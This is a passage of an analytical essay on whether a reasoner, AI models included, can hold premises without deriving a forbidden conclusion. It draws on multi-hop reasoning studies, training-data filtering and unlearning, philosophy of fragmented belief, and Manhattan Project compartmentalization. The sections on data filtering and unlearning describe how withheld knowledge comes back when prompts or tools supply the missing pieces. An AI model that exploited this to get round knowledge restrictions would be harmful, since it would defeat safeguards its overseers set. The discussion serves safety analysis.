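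Longer chains appear to need far more training. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models from scratch on a world of 500 people and 20 relations, with questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Two steps took about 20,000 training questions, three took about 200,000, and four took about two million. The main reason was the number of ways to combine relations, which grows from 400 for two steps to 160,000 for four. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, 20,000 questions were enough for four steps as well. They also found that models need more layers as the number of steps rises.

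On questions about real people and things, Balesni and colleagues thought that the gap between silent and written reasoning might be shrinking as models grow. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, provided stronger evidence in January 2026. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 had correctly answered about 10% of his two-step questions, while Gemini 3 Pro, a much newer Google model, correctly answered 60% of them and 34% of the three-step ones. All the models were at or near chance on four-step questions. But his questions used well-known facts, so his results don't show whether newer models can silently combine two facts learned in separate places, which earlier models completely failed to do.

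Relying on this weakness would be unwise, because current models usually write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and even the models of 2024 could combine separately learned facts that way. The failures of silent reasoning show that a system can hold two premises, know how to combine such premises, and still not derive the conclusion. But these failures affect every conclusion of the same form, so they don't count as restraint by the earlier test.

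### Keeping text out of the training

Another approach is to filter the training text so that the model never learns the unwanted material. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models of about seven billion parameters on text from which they had removed documents on a dangerous area of biology. These models did about as well on unrelated tests as one trained on unfiltered text, and a good deal of later training on the subject did not teach it to them. Unlearning, which removes material after training, had usually been much easier to undo.

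This is probably the best evidence that a model can lack a whole area of knowledge and still be competent elsewhere. But the models were small by 2026 standards, so they are a weak test of whether a stronger model could fill the gap from the ordinary science that the filter left in. The *Connecting the Dots* results are a reason to worry that it could. The filtered models could also still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it.

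Ilia Shumailov and colleagues had made that second point more generally in *UnUnlearning* (2024). A model that has lost some knowledge can still learn from what it reads, so once a user or a search tool supplies the missing pieces, it can behave as if it had never lost them. They concluded that even perfect unlearning would not be enough to keep a model from using forbidden knowledge, and that somebody would also have to filter the model's inputs and outputs. Similarly, a reasoner that has given up Cal's birth year could work it out again from his school record.

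Cutting off the training text at a certain date is a much cruder filter, but it could turn Swanson's case into an experiment. A model trained only on medical articles from before 1986 would have both halves of the fish-oil argument but no statement of the conclusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a more ambitious experiment in which a model is trained on nothing later than about 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

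A group based around the University of Zurich trained the Ranke-4B models on historical text with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946, mainly to study how people of those periods wrote and thought. At four billion parameters, the models are probably far too weak for Hassabis's test, so their failure to make a later discovery would reveal little about whether the older texts contained enough to reach it.

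A success would be more informative than a failure, provided that the training data included nothing from after the cut-off. That is hard to guarantee, because archives contain misdated scans and old books with modern introductions. General relativity also required new ideas, not just deduction from what physicists already believed, so a medical case like Swanson's would be a fairer test of whether a model draws conclusions that nobody has stated.

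## Beliefs held in separate fragments of one mind

The philosopher David Lewis, who taught at Princeton, once believed three things about the town: that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so if Lewis had believed everything his beliefs implied, he would have believed every statement. He didn't, and in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982) he explained that his beliefs were divided into fragments, which guided him in different situations.

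Lewis wrote that his beliefs were divided into overlapping *fragments*. A fragment is a set of beliefs that a thinker uses for some tasks but does not combine with the rest. One fragment contained his belief about the street, another contained his belief about the railroad, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent, and he was never in a situation where he had to use all of them at once. When he finally combined them, he changed his mind and concluded that both the street and the railroad ran roughly northeast to southwest.

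In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker used fragments to explain how people learn by deduction. If a thinker holds one premise in one fragment and a second in another, the conclusion may not follow from either fragment alone, and the thinker comes to believe it only by combining them. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* notes that Stalnaker used this to partly explain why people don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. He also thought that people with fragmented beliefs could act rationally, because different actions can rely on different pictures of the world if each is coherent.

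Andy Egan argued in "Seeing and Believing" (2008) that minds like ours may need to be divided. People tend to immediately believe what they seem to see, which is sometimes wrong. In a fully unified mind, a mistaken perception could immediately push out every belief that conflicts with it, including the ones that might have exposed the mistake. Some of those beliefs survive in other fragments if the mind is divided. In "Fragmented Models of Belief" (2021), Egan made a more general case for describing minds this way, but he left open many questions about when a fragmented believer counts as rational.

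Fragmentation could let a reasoner avoid a forbidden conclusion while keeping all its premises. Suppose one fragment contains "Ann is older than Ben" and Ann's birth year, and another contains "Ben is older than Cal" and Cal's birth year. Neither fragment alone implies that Ann is older than Cal. The first is still enough to work out how old Ann turned in 1970, or that Ben wasn't born in any year before Ann's birth year. The second supports similar conclusions about Ben and Cal.

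The question "When could Ben have been born?" creates a problem. The reasoner answers "1950 or later" using the first fragment and "1960 or earlier" using the second. To give the full range, it seems to need both fragments at once, and then it has all the premises for the forbidden conclusion.

### Information for one task and not another

A phone book sorted by name and one sorted by number contain the same listings, but only the second lets a reader quickly find out whose number is 545-3899. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) think human memory is similar. Their example is Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H, but if someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he can't remember.

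They describe such a mind with an *access table*. Each row gives a kind of situation, such as a question that somebody might ask, and the information that the person can use immediately in that situation. The person then does whatever best serves their aims, given the information in the row that applies. In the fuller version, each row contains a coherent set of probabilities. A row that contained both comparisons with Ben would therefore also contain the forbidden conclusion, so a reasoner that never reaches it needs a table like this:

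| Situation | Information the reasoner can use |
|---|---|
| Someone asks about Ann and Ben | Ann is older than Ben; Ann was born in 1950 |
| Someone asks about Ben and Cal | Ben is older than Cal; Cal was born in 1960 |
| Someone asks when Ben could have been born | Ben was born between 1950 and 1960 |
| Someone asks whether Ann is older than Cal | Nothing that settles it |

Jack's case is different, because one of his rows does contain the fact about his neighbour. Here no row contains the forbidden conclusion.

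Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, use these tables to answer the argument that a reasoner who never misses an obvious step must be omniscient. They require an obvious inference to be available when the thinker is attending to the sentences involved, but not necessarily in other situations. A competent thinker's table then includes every obvious step, though no single row contains them all. Gottlob Frege, for instance, understood the logical system he had invented, but didn't see that it led to a contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the case that produced it.

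A reasoner can therefore have the rule about "older than" available everywhere and use it freely on Dora, Ed and Flo, as long as no row contains the premises about Ann and Cal together.

The third row is the suspicious one, because the table doesn't show how the reasoner got the full range for Ben without combining its fragments. Elga and Rayo deliberately leave out such mechanisms, as is usual in decision theory.

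### Beliefs as answers to questions

Seth Yalcin proposed that people hold beliefs relative to questions. For example, William III had no view about nuclear war with France because he could not pose the question. Yalcin also proposed that a person's answers to different questions don't have to fit together. A reasoner could say whether Ann is older than Ben and whether Ben is older than Cal, yet have no view on whether Ann is older than Cal. But it might also fail to use either answer when someone asks about Ben.

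Hoek (2024), in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, requires more coherence than that. If someone believes that today is 13 March, in answer to "What date is it?", they surely also believe that it is March, in answer to "What month is it?" Hoek treats a question as dividing the possibilities into groups, one for each complete answer. One question is *part* of another if every complete answer to the second settles the first. His main rule is that a person's view on a question must match their view on each of its parts. Someone with one view on the ages of Alice and Bob, and another on the ages of Bob and Carmen, must therefore give Bob the same age in both.

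Applied to Ann, Ben and Cal, this rule produces the puzzling third row:

1. In answer to "When were Ann and Ben born?", the reasoner believes that Ann was born in 1950 and that Ben is younger. Its view about Ben alone must therefore include "1950 or later".
2. "When was Ben born?" is also part of "When were Ben and Cal born?" The reasoner's view on that question must therefore include "1950 or later" too, along with the beliefs that Cal was born in 1960 and that Ben is older.
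3. Together these imply that Ben was born between 1950 and 1960, so this becomes the reasoner's view about Ben alone.
4. "Is Ann older than Cal?" is not part of either question about two people, so the rule doesn't require any view on it.

The reasoner now gives the full answer about Ben and still lacks the forbidden conclusion. Only a range of years for Ben has passed between the two views. The view about Ann and Ben includes "1960 or earlier" but not the source of that limit, Cal.

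Asking "When were Ann and Cal born?" would join the fragments. Once the reasoner asks it, both birth years belong to a single view, which also contains the forbidden conclusion. In the model, "Is Ann older than Cal?" alone would not be enough, because it doesn't distinguish one birth year from another. In practice, though, anyone who hears that question will probably think of the years.

Hoek treats much of deduction as posing new questions, and he illustrates this with a puzzle. An unmarried man is looking at Kate, and Kate is looking at a married man. Is an unmarried person looking at a married person? In a survey by Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich, 86% of people answered that there wasn't enough information to tell. But it's easy to see that the answer is yes once someone asks whether Kate is married, even though that question adds no facts. If she is married, the unmarried man is looking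 at a married person, and if she isn't, she is an unmarried person looking at a married man.

Hoek's rule is too lenient in some places. It allows a believer to think that Hob is taller than Nob, Nob is taller than Cob and Cob is taller than Hob, because any two of these are consistent. Hoek's definitions also allow a reasoner to believe that Ann had turned 18 by the end of 1975 and Cal hadn't, without believing that Ann is older, a conclusion an actual person would hardly miss. "Is Ann older than Cal?" is not part of the question of which of them had turned 18 by then, since the answer "both" would leave it open.

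In other places the rule is too strict. In *Idle Questions*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal object that Hoek's account has omniscience problems much like those he set out to solve. For example, his account implies that anyone who believes that Ben was born in 1957, in answer to "In what year was Ben born?", must also believe that the year is divisible by 19, which few people would know without working it out.

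The result about Ben therefore proves that the combination is coherent by one reasonable standard. This goes further than the logics of awareness, because Hoek's rule specifies which information has to pass between the two views. But the result doesn't show that any real mind keeps its questions so separate.

### Whether fragments explain anything

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby doubts that fragments correspond to anything in the mind. He adapts Lewis's case to a man called Magellan, who believes that Apple Street runs north to south, that Banana Street runs east to west, and that the two streets are parallel. A defender of fragments predicts that Magellan will act on a belief when the fragment containing it is active. But Norby argues that a fragment's being active is nothing more than its guiding behaviour, so the prediction amounts to saying that Magellan acts on a belief whenever he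 is disposed to act on it.

A weaker claim, that believers act on each belief in some circumstances, doesn't distinguish belief from playing along. If someone says, "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat", a listener who knows the tooth isn't gold might still call him the man with the gold tooth.

Norby's charge applies to the table for Ann, Ben and Cal. The entry "nothing that settles it" in the last row describes a restrained reasoner but gives no reason to think one could exist.

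Elga and Rayo ask for rows that are fine enough to capture what a person does but broad enough to be systematic. Jack's two rows cover all his neighbours if he can generally recall an apartment from a name but not a name from an apartment. They also cite experiments in which the context predicts which beliefs people will use. In one, Stephan Lewandowsky and Kim Kirsner asked experienced bushfire commanders to predict how fires would spread. The commanders mostly expected a fire to follow the wind when they thought they had to control it, but mostly expected an identical fire to go uphill against the wind when they thought it was a back burn, lit on purpose to fight another fire.

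Norby could reply that the context alone provides the explanation and the word "fragment" adds nothing. That may be right about people. But someone who builds a divided mind can specify in advance which information will be available for each task, so calling that mind fragmented would at least yield definite predictions.

His evidence about memory raises a more practical worry. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it after seeing the letters "Sal", and such cues retrieve individual memories, whatever system stores them. In a mind with one general memory, a chance reminder of Cal could bring up his birth year while the reasoner was thinking about Ann.

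Fragments also help only when a conclusion depends on premises that the mind can store separately. Hoek points out that all of ordinary arithmetic follows from nine axioms, so deriving a simple law and deriving Fermat's last theorem both require combining the same nine beliefs. The same problem arises with Yudkowsky's mathematician and the number 333, because any fragment good enough at arithmetic to be useful already contains what is needed to find the factor 3.

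### Why fragments tend to join

In the 2021 paper, Elga and Rayo treat deciding what to think about next as a choice like any other. In their example, someone offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a long, complicated sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson can't see that at a glance. Before deciding, he works through it piece by piece, and what he learns at each step becomes available in every row of his table. He then turns down the bet. Elga and Rayo conclude that rationality often requires people to think in ways that make their minds more unified.

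This makes a division harder to maintain whenever it makes a task harder. If the reasoner would do better at some task by recalling facts about both Ann and Cal, it has a reason to recall them. It can keep those facts apart only if it counts combining them as a drawback, and it has to have that drawback in mind in exactly the situations where combining them would be useful.

Finding mistakes is one such situation. Suppose the reasoner had wrongly recorded Cal's birth year as 1940. One fragment would then imply that Ben was born in 1950 or later, and the other that he was born in 1940 or earlier. A reasoner who compared the two would notice the contradiction, but could find the error only by examining the facts behind each. Lewis corrected his picture of Princeton by putting his fragments together. Egan's defence likewise depends on letting fragments correct each other, so it supports temporary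 divisions much better than permanent ones.

### Who keeps a deliberate division in place

Nobody arranged the division in Lewis's beliefs, and he had no reason to preserve it. If someone had offered him a prize for an accurate map, he would presumably have put his beliefs together sooner. A deliberate division has to last even when the reasoner would benefit from joining the fragments, and even after the reasoner learns of the division. If the division affects only Ann and Cal, and the reasoner can still put Dora, Ed and Flo in order, it passes the earlier test for restraint. Whoever set up the division may then be the one refusing, since the reasoner never has an inference to decline.

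Fleisher's *Fragmentation and Old Evidence* suggests that some limits on access to information exist by design. He addresses the problem that a scientist who is already certain of an observation can't become more confident in a theory by learning the observation again, even though it may be excellent evidence for the theory. One natural way to judge the observation's value is to reason temporarily as if it were unknown. People can do this reasonably well, but the scientist still knows what she is setting aside.

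The weakness of deliberately dividing one's own mind is that the part that checks each pair of beliefs, to decide whether to keep them apart, has to look at both. Once it sees "Ann is older than Ben" next to "Ben is older than Cal", concluding that Ann is older than Cal takes no effort.

The keeper could instead go by labels, with a rule such as "never open Ann's file and Cal's file for the same task". A librarian can follow a similar rule about two sealed boxes without reading what is in them. The keeper would then know that the two files must stay apart, but not whether Ann or Cal is older.

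The designer should choose the labels, as well as find every supporting set, because a reasoner that chose its own labels would come close to hiding something from itself.

New information is also hard to sort into separate files. A school record for Cal can go into Cal's file, but a letter that mentions that Ann is ten years older than Cal belongs in neither Ann's file nor Cal's, and whoever decides where to put it has to read it. A keeper that sorts by labels alone would have to reject anything that mentions both people, including a lot of harmless material.

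### What would make a division last

A division between parts of a mind would last longest if no ordinary task gave the reasoner a reason to combine what the parts know. If one part handles Ann's pension and another handles Cal's schooling, they may work for years without needing each other's facts. Researchers studying fish oil and those studying Raynaud's syndrome were in much the same position.

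Giving each part of a mind separate tasks does not keep its beliefs separate if the parts share a memory. Suppose someone asks when Ann was born and then asks when Cal was born. Each question is harmless alone, but a reasoner that remembers its first answer while giving its second has both years in mind. Each part would need its own record of past conversations as well as its own facts.

A shared planner is probably the hardest thing to do without. Hoek (2022) argues in *Questions in Action* that choices confront people with questions, and that how people act depends on their answers. A planner that has to give an heirloom to the oldest of the three faces the question of who that is, so it has reason to consult both parts of the mind. It may do so without intending to break any rule.

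A mind divided in this way could still answer the question about Ben. One part would report "1950 or later", a second would report "1960 or earlier", and a third would combine these limits into a range. The third part would need to know only that both limits concern Ben. If it also learned that the first came from Ann's birth year and the second from Cal's, it would be one step from the forbidden conclusion. Without knowing these sources, it could give the right answer but could not explain it, and if the limits conflicted, it could not work out which fact was wrong.

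This weakens the dilemma about restraint, since the whole system fully answers the neighbouring question and no part of it holds the forbidden conclusion. But the system can do this only because somebody planned for that question and let exactly the right information through. Each new kind of question would need a similar arrangement, and a very capable reasoner is useful largely because it can handle questions nobody planned for.

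It is also doubtful that parts with separate memories and no common planner make up one mind. They resemble colleagues whose employer forbids them to share what they know. Secret weapons programs divided knowledge among their workers in this way.

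## Secret weapons programs and the workers who worked out the whole

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, employed well over 100,000 people at its peak. Most of them probably didn't know what they were making. Leslie Groves, the Army general in charge, wanted each worker to know only what their own job required. This rule of need-to-know, or *compartmentalization*, makes the project a test of whether an organisation can use its members' knowledge while keeping them from combining it.

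President Roosevelt asked for "absolute secrecy" when he approved the project in March 1942. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, officials came to read this as an order to hide even the existence of a secret project. Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security", a phrase that Wellerstein's *Knowledge and the bomb* uses as a chapter title. Badge colors reflected this compartmentalization, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy*. Construction workers and junior engineers usually wore red or blue badges, while a white badge admitted scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, to lectures by its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer.

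Most of the scientists at Los Alamos wanted to share everything freely. In a memo of 21 June 1943, Oppenheimer sought a compromise between them and Groves. Groves could make some concessions because, as Goldberg (1995) points out in *Groves and the Scientists*, he saw the scientists' work as crucial but only one of many components. Much of the other work could presumably proceed without anyone on site understanding the bomb.

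Open discussion also put a great deal within one person's reach. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed what he learned to the Soviet Union. Groves's security forces opened mail and listened to telephone calls but caught no spy at the laboratory, as Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?*

### What ignorance cost

At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, factories separated the uranium needed for the bomb from the much more common kind. Many of the operators watched dials and turned knobs to keep the needles within limits. Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos during the war, recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and that the people under them had no idea what they were doing. He told these stories about thirty years later, so the dialogue and figures may be inaccurate.

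By his account, Oak Ridge kept measuring its product wrongly despite instructions from Los Alamos. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to look. He saw workers wheeling about a tank of uranium solution, and they told him they would handle the purified material the same way. The Army had worked out how much material a bomb required and concluded that the plant would never hold that much, but it didn't know that a far smaller amount could start a deadly reaction in water.

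Feynman then walked through the whole plant and found something Segrè had missed. Large lots of boxes were stored in one room, and more boxes were in the room on the other side of the wall. Somebody responsible for only one room could have checked it carefully and found nothing wrong. "Is it safe to keep these boxes here?" is a neighbouring question because it sounds like it is about storage, but the answer depends on the physics that the Army wanted to confine to Los Alamos.

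An officer proposed that Feynman give the plant a list of safety rules without the reasons. This is like a reasoner storing the range for Ben's birth and then giving up the facts about Cal. Such a list works for the cases somebody has foreseen. Feynman answered that people couldn't obey the rules unless they understood them. A colonel thought about it for five minutes and let him explain everything. The staff then set up groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plant.

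Feynman's better-known story is about the group that used IBM punched-card machines to calculate how the bomb would behave. The Army had sent clever young men to run the machines and told them nothing. Feynman said they finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to tell them what the numbers meant. After that, they finished nine problems in three months, worked at night without supervision and invented better methods.

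Those figures amount to a ninefold speed-up from one lecture. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, gives a less dramatic account. The group went from less than one problem a month to the same final rate of three a month, finishing twelve between April and July 1945. But Archer attributes a major part of the gain to running up to three problems at once, with cards of a different colour for each, so that fewer machines stood idle. The group had also started using more powerful multiplying machines in November 1944, but these can't explain the jump by themselves, because the group finished no problems in March 1945. Archer relies on Feynman's own reminiscences for the lecture, and says only that it was "probably" in April.

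The operators thought of some improvements themselves after they learned the purpose of the work, so the lecture may partly explain why they ran problems in parallel. In Feynman's best example, the group found a mistake while rushing to finish an urgent problem. The operators noticed that an error on one card affected only nearby cards and spread slowly. They reran about ten cards around the error instead of all fifty, and caught up with the main run.

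They may not have needed to know about the bomb to see this, since the pattern was in the numbers. The lecture may have helped mostly by making them care. If so, the example is weaker evidence about a single mind, which could be fully committed to a task without knowing what one of its results implied.

Kenneth Nichols, the officer who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, recalled, however, that young women with no scientific training got more out of the Oak Ridge separation machines than the scientists who had developed them. The scientists kept stopping to investigate small movements of the needles. Not knowing the purpose of the work probably does little harm when the job is to hold a needle still, but it does more when workers have to notice a danger that nobody has told them to look for.

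### What outsiders noticed

Compartmentalization controls what passes between workers, but a project of this size also leaves traces outside. It uses supplies and money, moves people around, and has physical effects, and things people expect to find are missing because of it.

Supplies and money were hard to hide from those who handled them. Several members of Congress had noticed the large sums going to "Manhattan" and heard of some of the sites. In February 1945 one of them, Albert Engel, complained to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. Engel had heard that scientists had sold the President on "breaking down the atom", and that a barrel of the result would destroy Berlin and keep it burning for a year. He called such statements fantastic. His letter, which Wellerstein reproduces, is contemporary evidence that he was close to the truth without believing it, though he had heard it from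 informants and hadn't worked it out himself.

Feynman recalled that his group at Princeton had been shipping crates of equipment to Albuquerque for weeks, and that its members had orders not to buy their train tickets at the small Princeton station. He reasoned that if everyone else bought tickets elsewhere, he could safely buy his there. When he asked for a ticket to Albuquerque, the man at the station said, "Oh, so all this stuff is for you!" The man had connected two harmless facts, the crates and the ticket, but he was still far from working out that the project was building a bomb.

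Physicists outside the project were a security problem because they could guess what those inside were doing. In February 1942 Vannevar Bush, who then oversaw the research, suggested that if the work became promising, it might be best to bring in "practically every physicist in the country" with background knowledge of the subject and put them under control. That might have stopped them from talking, but so many physicists disappearing from their universities would also have been a clue.

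Seven Indian scientists on an official visit in early 1945 found out enough to ask for a tour of the uranium plant in Tennessee. Security officers looked for a leak. The visitors resented this and said they had deduced the project, as any technical person might have. American memos from February and March 1945 record the episode. They are good evidence of what the visitors claimed but weaker evidence that the visitors had deduced the project, since someone who had been tipped off would have had reason to say the same.

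Secret weapons tests left physical evidence far from the test sites. In late 1945, small black spots appeared on Kodak X-ray film. Julian Webb, a physicist at the company, traced them to radioactive cardboard from a mill in Indiana. He concluded that the first atomic test, in New Mexico on 16 July, had sent fallout into the river that supplied the mill's water. Webb's 1949 paper, *Fogging of photographic film by radioactive contaminants in cardboard packaging material*, identifies a contaminated run of cardboard from 6 August 1945, the day of the Hiroshima bombing.

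Webb had worked on the Manhattan Project, and everyone had heard of the atomic bomb by the time the spots appeared, although people sometimes tell this as the story of an outsider who discovered a secret test. According to his Physics Today obituary, *Julian H. Webb*, he spent part of the war separating uranium for the project in Berkeley and at Oak Ridge. Feynman recalled Oppenheimer naming him as one of the people who had to hear the safety talk. Webb therefore already held most of the premises, and he worked out where some of the fallout had gone. ORAU's *Kodak Film Fogged by the Trinity Test (1945)* says that he still waited until 1949 to publish because the finding was sensitive, and it reproduces a 1947 letter in which a Los Alamos consultant asked him about it.

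The most famous inference started from the absence of papers on nuclear fission. American physicists had begun to withhold them before the Army was involved, in what Wellerstein calls a self-censorship campaign. According to *Inference*, Glenn Seaborg's group in California discovered plutonium in December 1940 and wrote to the *Physical Review*, but the details did not appear until after the war.

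In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had vanished from recent foreign journals and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He had good reason to follow the subject, since he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. He wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume. The Nuclear Museum lists letters from 1942 to Stalin and to the physicist Igor Kurchatov, so the letters are well established, but the story about the journals comes from later retellings.

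Flerov was right, but the silence had other possible explanations. War had moved many physicists to different work. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, adds that Americans had a political reason to ignore a Soviet discovery after Stalin's pact with Hitler. That reason might explain why nobody answered Flerov's own paper, but not why the whole subject disappeared from the journals. The gap was informative because the journals had printed such papers while they seemed harmless, just as a database's refusal is informative if it refuses only when the answer would be harmful. To hide the change, editors would have had to keep printing dull papers about fission.

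His letter was also only one cause of the Soviet program. Soviet intelligence reported the British and American effort soon after June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg in *Bomb Geographies*. According to an archive's note on a letter from Kurchatov to the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria, both scientists and intelligence reports pushed Stalin to start a small program in late 1942 and early 1943.

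### What they could work out from public material

Much of the basic physics was in print before the secrecy began, so outsiders could also guess at how a bomb might work. In March 1944 the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction* published "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about an atomic bomb. The project's security officers suspected a leak and sent an agent called Riley to question the editor, John W. Campbell. Berger (1984), using the investigation's documents, reports that Campbell said Cartmill had no technical background and that he had supplied the technical material himself, partly from physics he had studied at MIT. Campbell had an obvious reason to deny a leak, however.

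"Deadline" was less impressive than its reputation suggests. Neither man had shown that he knew of the Manhattan Project, and atomic weapons were already a familiar subject. The Lyncean Group notes that Berger identifies several stories about them from 1934 onwards. Flying Cars and Food Pills mentions a 1940 magazine serial about a Nazi takeover of America with atomic power. With so many writers guessing, one was likely to sound well informed. SF Encyclopedia's *Cartmill, Cleve* records that fans later made "Deadline" a prime example in arguments about prediction. They had much less reason to remember the wrong guesses.

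According to Berger, quoted in The Vintage News (2021), another worry was that such stories might help people in compartmented programs understand "the broader context". A worker who knows only that a plant handles uranium lacks a premise needed to work out the whole program, and a magazine story can supply it.

In the 1960s, a government weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment to test whether physicists new to weapons work could produce a credible design from unclassified literature alone. According to a State Department notice quoted by the National Security Archive, three young physicists working part-time reached a workable design in about three years. The laboratory isolated them from its other staff, whose reactions could have shown them which ideas to drop. A summary from the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory says the isolation was meant to prevent leaks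 as slight as "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

Nobody built the design, and Wellerstein stresses in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Restricted Data: The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, 2012) that a design on paper is very far from a weapon. The Nuclear Museum reports that some experts doubted the participants' confidence and that the official critique is heavily redacted, so outsiders can't settle the matter. The participants also had an advantage over anyone guessing in 1943, because they knew that a bomb was possible and had a definite question to pursue.

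When the Energy Department released part of the final report in 1995, it withheld even the list of unclassified publications that the participants had read, as the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) points out. With the list, a reader would have known which few works in a library to combine, a step that Swanson had managed only by accident in the fish-oil discovery.

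American law can make such a conclusion secret no matter who reaches it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, described in *Security Classification of Information*, created a category called Restricted Data. According to the Livermore summary, it covers most information about nuclear explosives regardless of who develops it. In 1979 the government used the act to persuade a federal judge to block an article about the hydrogen bomb in *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine. The journalist Howard Morland said he had put the article together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped its case about six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter with similar material, and *The Progressive* then published the article.

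Morland's article is weaker evidence than the Livermore experiment about what published material implies. He had talked to people in the weapons industry, and their reactions could have given him hints. The public also learned from the lawsuit that the government thought something in the article was worth suppressing.

### How many never guessed

These cases probably make compartmentalization look less effective than it was, because people who guessed correctly had a story to tell after the war, unlike those who never guessed. One exception is a person who did calculations at Los Alamos, many of them for the theorist Robert Serber, and later gave an interview published by the Nuclear Museum. This person knew that the work was connected with the war, involved a lot of mathematics and might end the fighting quickly, and "didn't ask any questions".

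Manhattan Project workers who guessed its purpose and kept quiet, as they were supposed to, left no record. After Hiroshima, some workers may also have remembered a vague suspicion as a correct guess. The official history counts more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to Aftergood (2014), but a careless remark could start one even if nobody had inferred anything. Nobody can say with confidence what share of the workforce worked out the purpose.

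Unlike most Oak Ridge operators, Flerov, Campbell and presumably the Indian visitors knew some physics. Intelligence without that background may not have been enough. Archer notes that some of the operators in Feynman's computing group came from a detachment with the highest average score of any unit on the Army's classification test. They handled the results of bomb calculations every day, but the figures on their cards had no labels, and Feynman remembered their excitement when they learned what the numbers meant.

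This history suggests that a very capable mind would have trouble keeping a conclusion from itself by dividing into parts. Groves could give most of the work to people who lacked the physics to interpret it. If every part of the mind knows as much as a good physicist, each part is more likely to work out the whole, as Flerov did, than to miss it, as the dial operators did.

### An organisation and a single mind

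The Manhattan Project produced a result that depended on knowledge most of its parts never combined, which is close to what a mind divided into fragments would have to do. This was possible only because Groves, Oppenheimer and a few others understood the whole project and decided what everyone else needed to know. The organisation had reached the forbidden conclusion before it hired most of its workers, so a reasoner that copied it would already have derived the conclusion and would only be keeping it secret, as the database censor does.

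When the planners at Oak Ridge misjudged what the workers needed to know, the workers couldn't notice the mistake without the knowledge that the planners had withheld. A divided mind would have the same difficulty. It might give a confident wrong answer to a related question, and no part of it could object unless the part with the full knowledge checked the answer, as Segrè checked the plant.

In other ways, an organisation has a harder task than someone designing a mind. Its workers arrive with their own educations, read magazines and talk to their families, while the designer could deny the mind's parts any outside source. But the organisation's workers don't share a memory, which makes its task easier.

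Loyalty is harder to carry over from these workers to other reasoners. Workers who asked no questions had reasons such as patriotism or fear of losing their jobs. Their behaviour was closer to restraint than to the ignorance that Groves imposed, since some of them may have had enough clues to guess the project's purpose but avoided thinking about it. They could do that without knowing the answer, but they only had to do it for about three years. In August 1945 the government announced the bomb and published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it was made, so most of them no longer had an answer to avoid.

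## Believing a conclusion without deriving it

Some workers on the Manhattan Project may have been fairly sure what they were making without ever working it out. Mathematicians, too, are often almost certain of a statement that nobody has proved. A reasoner that declines to derive a forbidden conclusion may therefore still come to believe it.

A well-documented example is the belief that P does not equal NP, which means that some problems with easily checked answers cannot be solved efficiently. Gasarch's third poll of researchers, reported in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, found that 88% held this belief in 2019, up from 61% in 2002 and 83% in 2012. Among people known to have thought seriously about the problem, the 2019 figure was 99%. Lipton (2024), in *Guess Which Way?*, takes these figures as a sign of growing confidence.

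That is probably a mistake, because people could answer however they liked in 2002, when 22% said they didn't know, while the 2019 form offered only yes or no. Among those who gave an opinion, the figures are 87%, 91% and 88%, so confidence has hardly changed.

People can be sure of an answer even when they are sure that nobody is close to deriving it. Gasarch also asked people who thought P does not equal NP to imagine hearing from wise colleagues that somebody had settled the question, but not which way. Of the 89 who answered, 17 said they would switch sides, and Gasarch said he would too. He reasoned that somebody could find an efficient algorithm tomorrow, but that a proof that none exists seems very far away.

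Beliefs held without a derivation can also be wrong. In the same poll, the computer scientist Paul Beame said that researchers relied heavily on the strong exponential-time hypothesis, though he thought it might well be false. The strong hypothesis implies the ordinary exponential-time hypothesis, so if the disproof of the ordinary hypothesis that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October 2026 is correct, the strong one is false too. In *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, Aaronson notes that Lipton himself recommends staying agnostic about whether P equals NP.

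### Testing whether a number is prime

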